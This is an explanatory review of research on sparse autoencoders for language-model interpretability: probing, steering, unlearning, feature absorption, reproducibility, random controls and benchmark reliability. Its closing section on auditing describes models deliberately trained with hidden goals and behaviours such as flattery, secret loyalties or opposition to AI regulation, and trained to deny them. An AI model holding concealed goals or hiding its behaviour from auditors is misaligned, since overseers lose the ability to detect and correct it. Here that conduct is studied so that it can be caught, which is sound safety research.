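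They also tried eight SAE designs from the previous two years. Newer designs did slightly better at probing, but not by a statistically significant amount. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for comparing SAEs, supports the suspicion that reconstruction error was the wrong thing to optimise. One newer design, the Matryoshka SAE, was slightly worse on the usual measures but much better at keeping different concepts apart.

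### Steering and unlearning

Much of the excitement about SAEs was about steering, where Google DeepMind had some early success. *Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team* reports that a single SAE latent steered GPT-2 XL towards anger better than an existing steering direction did, though results for "wedding" were mixed.

*AxBench* (2025), by Wu and colleagues, compares steering methods on a much larger scale. Each test starts from a short description of a concept. The researchers use a language model to write labelled examples of text with and without the concept, train the methods that need examples, and have each method push the model towards the concept while it answers unrelated instructions. A second language model then grades every answer from 0 to 2 on three points: whether the concept is there, whether the answer still follows the instruction, and whether it reads fluently.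 The overall score is the harmonic mean,

$$\frac{3}{\frac{1}{c} + \frac{1}{i} + \frac{1}{f}},$$

or zero if any grade is zero. An answer that is full of the concept and perfectly fluent but ignores the instruction gets $(2, 0, 2)$ and scores 0, where an ordinary average would give it 1.33. This suits steering, which tends to fail by making a model babble about one subject.

The best way to steer the model was to ask it to include the concept, followed by fine-tuning, which adjusts the model's weights. SAEs were well behind. They were also not competitive at detecting concepts. One of the best detection methods was to subtract the average activations without the concept from the average with it. A developer who can write the prompt has little reason to steer with an SAE unless the prompt fails.

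The comparison is less conclusive about the latents themselves. The concepts came from automatically written descriptions of Gemma Scope latents, which can be wrong. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent described as "names of researchers and scientific authors" that picked out Italian subjects with an AUROC of 0.989. Using that latent to steer towards researchers would steer towards Italy instead, and the SAE would score badly because of the incorrect description. Jørgensen and Hansen (*Steering LLMs?*, 2026) later got SAEs to perform close to one of the fine-tuning baselines by choosing and labelling the latents with a supervised procedure, but this gives up some of the advantage of not needing labelled data.

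Unlearning means removing chosen knowledge from a model while leaving the rest intact. Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, tested it on two small Gemma models, using multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology. To exclude lucky guesses, they kept only the questions a model got right under all 24 orderings of the four answers. For one model, this left 172 of 1,273 questions.

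The obvious approach, setting latents for the unwanted subject to zero, had no noticeable effect. In one example, the researchers zeroed a latent for evolution and natural selection, and the model still answered a question about bacteria in bats correctly with a probability above 0.99. They had to force the latent down to around −18 or −20 whenever it became active, and then the model gave one particular wrong answer with equally high probability.

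Farrell and colleagues then did this with ten or more latents at once and compared the result with Representation Misdirection for Unlearning, an existing technique that fine-tunes the model to scramble its activations on hazardous text. Both methods could remove about the same amount of knowledge. The SAE method did more damage to answers on unrelated subjects such as history and geography, but less to the model's ability to predict ordinary web text. Farrell and colleagues judged its side effects to be similar or larger overall, and said that SAEs or the way of intervening with them would have to change a lot to compete. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) soon claimed a more successful version of the same idea.

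A control experiment makes even the partial success hard to interpret. Farrell and colleagues used the biology latents to determine when to intervene, but pushed the activations in random directions instead of the latents' own. In one model this ruined the unlearning, as expected if the latents' directions carry the relevant knowledge, but in the other model random directions worked just as well. In that second model, the latents may have only detected biology questions, and any large push may have been enough to spoil the answer.

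### Where SAEs helped

The most convincing use of SAEs was finding problems in datasets. Smith and colleagues found that one of the latents that best separated their harmful prompts from their harmless ones responded to question marks, because only the harmless dataset contained questions. They doubt they would have noticed this with linear probes alone, short of reading through the data by hand. Bricken and colleagues similarly found that their classifier treated instructions about academic formatting as a sign that a prompt was harmless.

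Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that seemed to respond to ungrammatical text in CoLA, a well-known collection of sentences labeled as grammatical or ungrammatical. Its response often didn't match the labels, but many of the sentences in dispute really were ungrammatical. When three language models voted on 1,000 sentences, the majority vote differed from a quarter of the labels. On those sentences, the single latent did much better than a linear probe. But the two were about equally accurate over all the sentences, so the latent must have done somewhat worse on the ones with correct labels.

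A linear probe could find the same errors. In another dataset, text written by a language model usually ended in a full stop, while human text more often ended in a space. The team had found this pattern with an SAE, and found it again by running a linear probe over 2.8 million tokens of other text and looking at what activated the probe most. In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, Kantamneni and Engels still considered this the best case for SAEs. The SAE method took much less work because tools for browsing latents already existed. They also thought the probe method would fail on some datasets, for example if the accidental pattern was only the second or third most important thing the probe had learned.

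Karvonen, Pai and colleagues (2024), in *Sieve*, applied SAEs to a real problem at the company Benchify. Benchify used a language model to write tests that feed unusual inputs to software, and wanted the tests to avoid regular expressions, which are compact codes for matching patterns in text. The model kept using them, and neither better prompts nor having a second model rewrite the answers had solved the problem. The researchers trained SAEs on Python code and steered Llama 3.1 8B with the latents that responded to regular expressions. This beat the baselines, including steering with directions from supervised probes.

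In *Sam Marks's Shortform*, the interpretability researcher wrote that, if true, this was the first known use of SAEs on a problem found in the wild. The fine control surprised him, because SAE steering often has side effects. He thought there was about a 30% chance that the team had just been unlucky with the data for its probes. A commenter asked why the team hadn't simply checked the output for regular expressions and regenerated it when one appeared. The team had not thought of that and expected it to work well. The company had not put the SAE version into production. The SAE method therefore beat the baselines in the study, but it was not compared with checking and regenerating, which is simpler than any of them.

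### How much do the defeats show?

An SAE probe starts at a disadvantage to a linear probe because it can use only directions fixed in training before the task was specified, and it reads them from activations that have already lost some information. A commenter on Smith and colleagues' post called the experiment unfair for this reason, since a linear probe is more or less the ideal tool when labels are clean. An SAE probe can do better only if its restrictions steer it away from accidental patterns. The ordinary 113-task comparison is therefore rather uninformative. The tests with scarce data, noisy labels and changed inputs are much more informative, because useful restrictions should help under those conditions.

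The DeepMind researchers came to doubt that even a perfect SAE should have won. "Harmful intent" might not be a simple combination of a few concepts in the model. An SAE might also represent accidental patterns as cleanly as relevant ones, in which case sparsity would not steer a probe toward the relevant ones. Their own question-mark latent is an example. A language model certainly represents question marks, so a perfect SAE would have a latent for them, and a probe restricted to one latent might well select it. A probe with few latents can still make this mistake, though a person can spot it easily.

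Some of the evidence counts against the SAEs themselves. The reconstruction experiment suggests that they dropped something relevant, and the "living room" latent was narrower than the concept it seemed to represent. Smith and colleagues guessed that several of these explanations were true, and found it hard to draw a clear conclusion.

The case against the SAEs of 2024 is strong for properties that people can name and label. Two teams with some members in common got similar results across over a hundred tasks and two families of models. Smith and colleagues also cite work by Apollo Research in which linear probes beat SAE probes at detecting deception. Goodfire, an interpretability company, has objected that such evaluations mostly used clean labels and data close to the training data. That is true of many of the tasks, but the evaluations also included settings with noisy labels and changed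 inputs. The evidence on steering and unlearning is more limited.

The tests leave open whether SAEs are useful when nobody has labels. This is hard to test because tasks with measurable results usually come with labelled examples, which can be used to train a probe. Smith and colleagues reply that if SAEs were a big step forward, compelling cases where they beat the baselines should be easier to find. That is reasonable, but the search was short and concentrated on tasks that are easy to score.

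Marks gives an example of a task that suits SAEs better. He and his colleagues had a classifier that predicted people's professions from short biographies and relied partly on gender. They used SAE latents to find and remove the gender information without any labelled data that separated gender from profession. A simple method based on deleting words also did well. Marks accepts this as a sign that the task was easier than he had thought, but he still thinks few other techniques could attempt a harder version.

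The reader who called the DeepMind test unfair also argued that the model might have its own concept that resembles harmful intent and agrees with the dataset's labels 98% of the time, but isn't the same. A probe trained on the labels will learn the dataset's version, so it would beat an SAE that found the model's version, even though the model's version is the one interpretability researchers want to know about. The reader suggested testing whether SAEs can predict what the model will do next, such as whether it is about to refuse.

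## Do sparse autoencoders find concepts the model actually uses?

An SAE can perform worse than a linear probe and still represent the model more accurately. It can also do well on a practical task using latents that play no part in the model's computation. Lamsiyah and colleagues therefore separate usefulness from recovery, description and mechanism. Suppose a latent is active on customer complaints. The SAE has recovered a feature if the model has its own direction for complaints and the latent's direction matches it. The label "complaints" is a good description if someone who knows only that label can predict which new texts will activate the latent. The latent is part of the mechanism if the model apologises because of activity along that direction.

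Mechanism is the hardest of these to establish. The usual test is to edit a latent and see whether the output changes as expected, but an edit can produce the expected change through activations that the model never uses on real text. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a counterexample by Makelov and colleagues that can be reproduced with two activations. Let $a_1$ be 1 in sentences about Paris and −1 in sentences about Tokyo, and suppose that no later layer uses it. Let $a_2$ be 0 in all ordinary text, but suppose that raising it to 1 would change the model's answer from "Japan" to "France". The direction $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ separates Paris from Tokyo perfectly. Replacing a Tokyo sentence's value along this direction with the Paris value changes its activations from $(-1, 0)$ to $(0, 1)$, and the model answers "France" because $a_2$ is now 1.

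Researchers may also make the opposite mistake and conclude that a model doesn't use a concept when it does. If the model computes the same thing in two places, deleting the concept from one of them may change nothing.

### Splitting and absorption

Larger SAEs tend to divide a concept among several latents, which researchers call feature splitting. Where a small SAE has one latent for mathematics, a larger one may have separate latents for algebra and geometry. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) reports that an SAE for Gemma 2 2B had one latent for words starting with lowercase "l" and another for words starting with uppercase "L". This split does little harm, since both latents are easy to find and label. But feature splitting means that the number of concepts an SAE finds depends partly on how many latents the researcher gave it.

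Feature absorption is worse, because it makes a latent's label wrong in cases people are unlikely to check. It happens when one feature implies another, as the word "short" implies "starts with S". Suppose the model represents these as perpendicular directions of length one, $t$ for "short" and $s$ for "starts with S", each active at strength 1. The activations for "short" are then $s + t$. An SAE with one latent for each direction must activate both, for a sparsity penalty of $2\alpha$. If the "short" latent instead has the direction $(s+t)/\sqrt{2}$, it can reconstruct the activations by itself at strength $\sqrt{2}$, for a penalty of about $1.41\alpha$. Reconstruction is perfect either way, so training favours the dictionary with the lower penalty. The "starts with S" latent still activates on other words that start with S, but not on "short".

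The saving depends on "short" never occurring without "starts with S". If $t$ could be active alone, the merged latent would wrongly add $s$ to the reconstruction. Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with four artificial features. The SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently, but when one feature occurred only alongside another, it merged those two in this way.

They also found the "short" example in a real SAE. One latent detected words starting with S fairly well, with an F1 score of 0.81. (F1 combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of S words detected.) That latent was inactive on "short", where a latent specific to that word was active instead. Setting the "short" latent to zero badly damaged the model's ability to name the word's first letter, but the damage nearly disappeared if the researchers first removed the "starts with S" component from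 the latent. This is good evidence that the model was using information in the latent that its obvious label, "short", leaves out.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and found more of it in larger and sparser SAEs. They studied how SAEs represent the first letters of words, because the right answers are known. Their results therefore don't show how common absorption is for concepts such as deception. If it occurs there too, a "deception" latent could stay inactive on the kinds of deception that have their own latents.

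Matryoshka SAEs are designed to discourage this. Their latents form nested groups, and training requires the smallest group to reconstruct the activations by itself, then the next larger group, and so on. If the smallest group includes "starts with S" but not "short", that group's squared error on "short" is 2 when the "starts with S" latent is zero and 1 when it is active, so training favours keeping it active. That fits the design's good results on *SAEBench* at keeping concepts apart, though it protects only the general concepts that end up in the smaller groups.

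### Different runs, different dictionaries

If an SAE finds the model's own concepts, training it again from a different random starting point should find the same ones. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs on the small model Pythia-160M, using the same data in the same order and changing only the starting values. They paired each of the 32,768 latents in one SAE with a unique partner in the other, making the pairs as similar as possible overall. They did this once using encoder weights and once using decoder directions. A latent counted as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each case. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.) Only 42% of latents were shared. For SAEs with about 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B,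 30% were shared.

Separate training runs can give an SAE different latents because the training loss has many low points, and the starting values influence which one the SAE reaches. If a model had a feature for each day of the week and an SAE had only two latents for them, one run might separate weekdays from weekends and another might separate the start of the week from the end, at nearly the same loss. A person could easily label the latents from either run.

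Many of the unshared latents in the experiment were easy to label. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well. Its partner in the other SAE pointed almost perpendicular to it and had a different meaning.

With nine SAEs, about 35% of latents still appeared in only one, and the curve that best fit the trend as SAEs were added levelled off above zero. This is evidence against one possible defence of SAEs, that a model has more features than a dictionary can hold, so each run finds a different sample of real ones. That defence fits the finding that the rarest latents were the least likely to recur, but it also predicts that training more SAEs should eventually leave hardly any latents that appear in only one.

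How much runs agree also depends on the SAE's design. Earlier studies of smaller SAEs on GPT-2, which used the older ReLU design with a sparsity penalty, found that runs shared more than 90% of their latents. Paulo and Belrose also found this design more stable than TopK. Dictionaries from different runs became more alike with longer training and less alike with more latents. The scaling that improved reconstruction in 2024 therefore probably made the lists of concepts less reproducible.

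A canonical set of features would be unique, complete and made up of features that can't be broken down further. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, 2025) uses two methods to test whether SAEs find such a set. The first, stitching, moves latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one. Some can replace similar latents in the smaller SAE, but others improve it when added, which shows that its set of features was incomplete. The second method trains another SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the first one's decoder directions instead of activations. The meta-SAE often splits a latent into more general parts. Chanin and colleagues cite the example of a latent for Einstein, which splits into parts such as "German", "physicist" and "starts with E".

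The sparsity penalty explains the Einstein latent in the same way it explains absorption, since the penalty is smaller for one active latent than for three. The latent isn't necessarily a mistake, because the model may well represent Einstein as a concept in his own right. But it is hard to list all of a model's concepts if a larger SAE keeps adding entries and the entries themselves have parts. Leask suggests either looking for canonical units by other methods or choosing the SAE size that suits the task.

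### Random models and random dictionaries

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested what SAEs find in a model that has learned nothing. They took Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and replaced the weights with random numbers. In one version, they kept the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token at the model's input. As a further control, they gave each token a new random embedding every time it appeared, so the model could not recognise repeated tokens.

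They then sampled 100 latents from each SAE and gave them automated interpretability scores. To produce the scores, a language model used each latent's description to judge whether the tokens marked in a text were the ones that activated it. In many settings, latents from random models scored about as well as latents from trained ones. Only the control with changing embeddings fell to around chance. The usual reconstruction measures were also often similar for trained and random models.

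The examples show how this can happen. In a random model, a given word still produces similar activations each time, so an SAE can learn latents for single words. Heap's team found latents for "trainers", "papers" and "tasks", which are easy to describe even though the model has learned nothing about them. In the later layers of the trained models, the typical latent was active on a wider variety of tokens, and some of these broad latents also had accurate descriptions. The random models had no comparable latents, but the average score didn't reflect this difference.

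The result is therefore stronger evidence against the automated scoring than against SAEs, and Heap and colleagues say they are not claiming that SAEs find nothing extra in trained models. The descriptions could also be poor. One latent in a random model was active on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark", but the language model described it as nouns for individuals or entities with authority over something.

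Korznikov and colleagues first tested SAEs on artificial data, where the true features are known. The features were 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, and each example was the sum of about 20 of them. Some features were much more common than others, as in real text. The SAEs had the right number of latents and the right sparsity. Three of the four designs (BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka) explained around 71% of the variance but recovered only 7–9% of the features, almost all of them among the most common. TopK recovered 43%.

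When all the features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, while BatchTopK recovered 3 out of 3,200. So the features were recoverable, but an SAE could reconstruct the data fairly well without recovering them.

The percentages themselves probably don't apply to language models. The artificial data have 20 active features in 100 dimensions, which is more crowded than the about 160 active latents in 2,304 dimensions in the team's main comparison on Gemma 2 2B. Results on artificial data can also be very sensitive to the settings. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe another experiment in which TopK's recovery fell from 98.4% to 23.4% when the number of active latents per input rose from 20 to 50.

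For real activations, Korznikov's team trained SAEs in which some parts were random. One version had fixed random decoder directions, drawn to match the overall spread of the activations. Another had a fixed random encoder. In a third, the directions could move during training, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. These are the results for BatchTopK SAEs at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B:

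| SAE | Variance explained | Probing accuracy with one latent | Editing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Directions kept near random | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Directions fixed at random | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Encoder fixed at random | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

Guessing would give a probing accuracy of 0.5. The editing test changes one fact in the model, such as which country Paris is in, and checks whether other facts about Paris stay the same. The SAE with near-random directions scored 0.88 on automated interpretability, compared with 0.90 for the fully trained one.

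However, latents in the near-random SAE can still move substantially towards real features. Requiring a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with the starting direction lets a latent turn by up to 37 degrees. A latent could start at a random direction $r$ and end at $0.8r + 0.6f$, where $f$ is a real feature perpendicular to $r$. Its similarity to $f$ would then be 0.6, whereas two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02 in absolute value. Korznikov's team correctly calculate that such a latent has practically no chance of reaching a similarity of 0.8 with a given feature, but it can carry a good deal of information about the feature without getting that close.

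The SAEs with fixed random parts are a cleaner test. They do much worse at reconstruction and noticeably worse at editing, but come surprisingly close on probing. With 73,728 latents to choose from, one may well correlate with a given concept by luck. In the team's comparisons, the fully trained SAE was significantly better at reconstruction in 30 out of 30, at probing in 21 out of 30 and at editing in 20 out of 30. The team's word "match" therefore seems too strong. The team seems right to call the findings a critique of how researchers evaluate SAEs and "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm".

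### How reliable are the benchmarks?

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, May 2026) examined the tests in *SAEBench*, the standard collection of SAE tests. A good test should at least give the same SAE the same score twice. Chanin ran each test five times on one SAE, changing only the random seed, and calculated how far apart scores from two single runs must be before the difference is likely to be real.

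To be distinguishable, two scores had to differ by 0.008 for probing with five latents on 113 datasets, and by 0.035 for probing with one latent on the original five datasets. The second figure is larger than the gap between 0.721 and 0.692 in the table above, though Korznikov's team averaged over three seeds, so their comparison is somewhat more reliable than this suggests. Targeted probe perturbation zeroes the latents that matter most for recognising one class and checks whether the other classes are unaffected. At one setting, its average score was 0.094, and two scores had to differ by 0.083 to be distinguishable.

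More seriously, that test's scores fell at some settings as SAEs trained. So did scores for spurious correlation removal, which measures how well zeroing latents removes a bias from a classifier. Taken at face value, these results would mean training makes SAEs worse. Chanin recommends using neither test.

Small differences between designs were especially hard to detect. Chanin trained four variants of the Matryoshka SAE with three random seeds each. The differences between variants clearly exceeded the noise on only seven of 34 measures, four of which measured reconstruction. On several of the others, a different variant scored best with each seed.

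This weakens the evidence for many of the small design improvements reported so far, and researchers may have missed some real improvements for the same reason. It weakens the negative results on practical tasks less. The most reliable test in the audit was the 113-dataset test from Kantamneni and colleagues' study of whether SAEs help with probing.

### The precedent of saliency maps

Researchers working on image classifiers had already had a similar experience. Saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that seem to matter most to a classifier's answer, were once a standard way to explain classifiers. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues randomised a trained network's weights layer by layer, starting from the output, and compared the maps before and after. Some kinds of map changed a lot, as they should. But maps from a popular method called guided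 backpropagation barely changed when the upper layers became random. They still outlined the object in the picture, much as a simple edge detector would, so they looked convincing for reasons that had little to do with what the network had learned.

Later papers disputed the test. Yona and Greenfeld argued in 2021 that some of the results reflected the image tasks the team had chosen more than the maps. In 2023 Binder and colleagues pointed out that randomising a network from the top down preserves strong signals from the lower layers, so even a good map should change only partly. They also showed that uninformative maps could pass the test easily.

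Similar objections apply to the SAE controls. Heap's random models still preserve word identity, so an SAE that detects it has found something real. A random control is therefore most informative when researchers decide in advance what should disappear, such as broad latents with accurate descriptions, and measure that.

Such controls take little enough compute to run early, since each of Korznikov's SAEs took about 12 hours on one GPU. But researchers need to repeat them as models grow. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues compared a trained one-layer model with a random one, and their interpretability scores separated the two well. Heap and colleagues likewise found lower scores for random models at the smallest sizes, but the gap narrowed in larger models. The 2023 result was correct for a one-layer model but a poor guide to the much larger models on which researchers were training SAEs a year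 later.

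## What did Google DeepMind decide in 2025, and has later evidence supported it?

Later evidence mostly supports Google DeepMind's decision, which was narrower than concluding that SAEs do not work. SAEs still do not generally beat simpler methods, but a few uses have held up, and Anthropic has used SAEs to watch for bad behaviour while training its models.

### The March 2025 decision

Smith and colleagues said they would give lower priority to "fundamental SAE research for the moment", meaning research to understand and improve SAEs themselves. They would keep using SAEs as one tool among others. In the short term, they planned to compare versions of a model to see what had changed, and to study models deliberately trained to deceive and models that reason at length before answering.

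The Google DeepMind researchers argued from a forecast that SAEs were unlikely to transform interpretability any time soon, and plausibly never would. They thought the same of close relatives such as transcoders, which predict a model component's output from its input. In their view, the field's large investment in SAEs had made most sense while SAEs might transform everything else in interpretability. They no longer expected that a little extra work would make models easy to understand.

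This argument can be right even if SAEs are useful. To use invented numbers, suppose a method is worth 100 if it transforms the field and 3 if it is only useful. With a 10% chance of transformation, its expected value is $0.1 \times 100 + 0.9 \times 3 = 12.7$. If the chance drops to 1%, the expected value drops to about 4. A team with another project worth 5 should now switch, even though the method is as useful as before. The DeepMind team reasoned in roughly this way.

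The team also advised researchers still working on SAEs to focus less on the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction, and more on what limits SAEs in practical tasks and how to measure it. They suggested looking for ways to train SAEs of acceptable quality with less compute, and found the Matryoshka design's progress on absorption encouraging. They said they could return to SAE research if there were progress on the core problems, or if they saw a particularly important and tractable research direction.

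The post includes a small example of the measurement work they had in mind. Researchers often rate an SAE's interpretability by sampling latents at random and averaging their scores, so each latent counts equally, however often it is active. Suppose 95 of an SAE's 100 latents are clear and each is active on 1% of tokens, while the other five are unintelligible and each is active on half of them. The usual average would rate 95% of the latents as clear. But the average token activates 0.95 clear latents and 2.5 unintelligible ones, so nearly three quarters of the active latents a person would see are unintelligible. Smith and colleagues tried weighting each latent's score by how often it is active.

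The forecast would look wrong if SAEs had since started beating well-built baselines on many kinds of tasks. The suspicion that the field had over-invested is much harder to check, because nobody knows what the same people would have found by working on something else.

### Known and unknown concepts

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that the good and bad results for SAEs come from different kinds of tasks. In probing, steering and unlearning, someone names a concept at the start, and the method has to detect, add or remove it. In other tasks, the method has to find the concept. Peng and colleagues think SAEs may be weak when the concept is known and are especially powerful when it is unknown. They first circulated the argument in 2025 and published it in 2026 at ICML, a large machine-learning conference.

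"Unknown" here means only that the researcher could not have said in advance which concept would answer the question. For example, an editor knows what surprise is but may not know that surprising headlines get more clicks.

Their main example is a method for generating hypotheses, which Movva and coworkers published in 2025. It starts with a large collection of texts, each paired with a number, such as news headlines and how much readers engaged with them. The researchers train an SAE on embeddings, lists of numbers that represent whole texts, and select the latents that best predict engagement. A language model then describes what each latent responds to, and each description becomes a hypothesis about what engages readers. The researchers compared this method with asking a language model for hypotheses directly, with older methods based on topics and word sequences, and with their own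 procedure without the SAE. The SAE version produced more statistically significant hypotheses, and human raters found them more helpful.

That is a win over real competitors on a kind of task that barely appeared in the tests of 2024 and early 2025. Movva co-led both the study and the position paper, so an independent replication would make the result more convincing.

The other main example comes from Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, who used a close relative of the SAE to study how a model writes rhyming couplets. The model ended its first line with "grab it" and its second with "rabbit". Before it began the second line, a latent for words that rhyme with "it" was already active, and so was one for "rabbit". This suggested that the model had picked its rhyme in advance, and experiments that changed the activations supported that. Researchers would not have thought to train a probe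 for "rabbit" at that point, because the word had not yet appeared in the text.

Peng and colleagues also explain why a flawed SAE can still be useful for discovery. Suppose a latent for questions in headlines is active on only 60% of the headlines that contain one. It would miss two in five as a detector, but it can still lead a researcher to suspect that questions matter. The researcher can then label all the headlines for questions directly and test the hypothesis without the SAE, which will show if it was wrong.

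They drew this line partly to fit the results, since they arrived at it by sorting a handful of existing studies. The failures also came from comparisons with strong baselines, while the couplet study had no baseline. Part of the pattern may therefore arise because researchers have good baselines for known concepts and few for unknown ones. When the SAE-probing team built a baseline for finding faults in datasets, a linear probe found the same fault as the SAE but took more work.

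Still, the distinction is more than an attempt by SAE supporters to defend the method. In March 2025 Smith and colleagues had already listed hypothesis generation and auditing models among the "signs of life" for SAEs. They also listed unlearning in image-generating models, which is a success with known concepts. Steering a model away from regular expressions is another. Peng and colleagues acknowledge such successes and say they do not rule out more, which makes their position more accurate but also harder to refute. The more informative evidence comes from studies that came out after they made the distinction.

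### Steering with better-chosen latents

*AxBench* tested SAE steering with latents whose automatically written labels were sometimes wrong. Jørgensen and Hansen wanted to see how well latents steer when the labels are good. They took posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums, covering subjects from cooking to law, where users tag their own posts. For each latent in an SAE for Gemma 2 9B, they measured the share of a post's tokens on which the latent was active, and looked for tags that this share predicted well.

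They kept only tags with at least 50 posts, dropped latents that scored poorly on a test of influence over the model's output, and then kept the 50 best-matching pairs of latent and tag. They also chose a steering strength for each pair from 20 candidates, whereas *AxBench* had used a single strength for all latents. To avoid rewarding lucky choices, they picked the strength on some instructions and scored it on others.

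On several forums, the latents steered about as well as LoRA had in *AxBench*. LoRA is a low-compute form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of extra weights. Prompting still worked better. The researchers also tried to steer Llama 3.1 8B with a different set of SAEs, but this did not work well.

Their examples show what a decent score involves. With a latent for alcohol turned up, the model correctly translated "good evening" into French and then advised the user to drink responsibly, which scored 1.5 out of 2. With a latent for China turned up, the model answered a request for places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama with a guide to Beijing, which scored zero for ignoring the instruction.

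Keeping only the best pairs makes this a different test from the original. *AxBench* starts with a concept and tests how well each method can steer towards it, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen start with the latents that match some tag unusually well. When they gave the selected latents their old, automatically written labels, the selected latents still steered better than randomly chosen latents with the same kind of label, so the improvement came partly from choosing better latents and only partly from labelling them better. Random latents with the old labels scored about as badly as *AxBench* had reported, so the original result replicated.

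The comparison with LoRA is also flawed because the LoRA score comes from the original benchmark and its original concepts. Jørgensen and Hansen reran prompting on their new tags, but not LoRA. Prompting improved too, possibly because a tag such as "baseball" is easier for a model to follow than a long automatic description, and LoRA might have improved for the same reason.

The finding that many latents affect the output in the way a good label predicts still holds, and it is more than critics might have expected. Jørgensen and Hansen themselves doubt that this kind of steering has much use in products, since it works by damaging the model in a controlled way. They see it mainly as a way for researchers to check whether a latent's label is right, which is close to the role Smith and colleagues had left for SAEs.

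### The language-steering gap

A much worse result for SAEs comes from CLaS-Bench, a test of whether a method can make a model answer in a chosen language. Gurgurov and colleagues ran it on Llama 3.1 8B in 32 languages, and Lamsiyah and colleagues reanalyse the scores in their October 2026 survey:

| Method | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Difference between average activations | 84.5 |
| LAPE, which uses language-specific neurons | 80.1 |
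| Prompt in English | 67.7 |
| Prompt in the target language | 67.3 |
| Direction from a linear probe | 48.6 |
| Difference between average SAE latents | 42.3 |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 23.6 |
| Principal component analysis | 15.1 |

Ordinary steering with a difference between average activations scored highest. The SAE version uses differences between latents instead, and scored half as high. Ordinary steering also beat prompting here, unlike in *AxBench*.

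The score is the harmonic mean of how often the answer is in the right language and how relevant it is. A method that always got the language right but whose answers were only 27% relevant would score $2 \times 1 \times 0.27 / 1.27 \approx 0.43$, about the same as the SAE method. So we can't tell from the score alone whether the SAE method failed to change the language or changed it but made the answers much less relevant.

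Lamsiyah and colleagues accept that the simple method won but do not put the whole gap down to the SAE. SAEs were available for only five of the model's layers, and the two methods ended up at different ones, layer 20 for the simple method and layer 25 for the SAE. The reported settings are also inconsistent. The scores are for a steering strength of 5, but the text of the original paper gives 15 as the SAE's best. Lamsiyah and colleagues can rule out one explanation, which is that the SAE's imperfect reconstruction damaged the activations. If $x$ is the original activations and $\hat{x}$ the reconstruction, the method computes a new reconstruction $\hat{x}'$ with the edited latents and passes on

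$$x' = \hat{x}' + (x - \hat{x}).$$

With no edit, $\hat{x}' = \hat{x}$ and the model gets back exactly what it started with.

Their caution about the settings is reasonable, but the missing layers seem a weak excuse, because the simple method did best at layer 20, one of the five layers that had an SAE. The linear probe's low score is more interesting, because probes are excellent at detecting known concepts, yet the probe's direction steered little better than the SAE's. A direction that separates two kinds of text well is not necessarily good for steering, so steering results are weaker evidence of how well an SAE represents a concept than they seem.

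### Why studies disagree

In their survey, Lamsiyah and colleagues found that many apparent contradictions between studies come from comparisons with different goals, baselines or information. For example, someone steering a chatbot into Korean wants to strengthen the model's representation of Korean, while someone building a multilingual search engine wants to remove it so that a query can match documents in any language. SAEs can fail at the first task and help with the second without contradiction.

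The choice of baseline can change a result even within one study. Researchers amplified a set of sentiment-related SAE latents in Gemma 2 2B while the model classified short texts as positive or negative. This raised the F1 score from 45.3 to 82.5 with one prompt, but only from 86.4 to 89.4 with another. If the researchers had tried only the first prompt, they could have reported that SAEs nearly doubled performance, even though switching to the second prompt without SAEs would have raised the score slightly more.

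Other SAE studies use information that a working system would not have. In one, a team repaired wrong answers to questions by adjusting latents until the model produced the correct next token. The team had to supply that token, and tested only questions where misleading documents were known to confuse the model. The study shows that changing the latents can fix such errors, but it does not give developers a way to find the errors.

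The survey recommends starting with a well-tuned probe to detect a known property, and trying ordinary steering directions before turning to an SAE to control the output. An SAE becomes more attractive if the same dictionary can serve many questions, if the aim is discovery, or if it has shown an advantage in precision or cost. The DeepMind team had reached nearly the same position with far fewer studies. The survey does not isolate how much of the remaining disagreement comes from the SAEs and how much from the methods for choosing and using latents. Lamsiyah and colleagues propose an experiment that would vary these separately, with the same labels and the same amount of tuning for every method.

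### Auditing models for hidden behaviour

Auditors look for bad behaviour without knowing what it is, so SAEs should help them if SAEs are good at discovering unknown concepts. Marks and colleagues ran an auditing game in 2025 in which some researchers trained a hidden goal into a model and others, who did not know the goal, tried to find it. Games like this make discovery measurable, but when auditors with many tools succeed, it is hard to tell how much each tool contributed.

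In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) measured each tool's contribution separately. They made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours such as flattery, secret geopolitical loyalties or opposition to AI regulation, and trained them not to confess. An AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 then investigated each version. It could always chat with the model, and had one additional tool in each condition. A run succeeded if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right. With 16 runs per model, there were 896 runs per tool.

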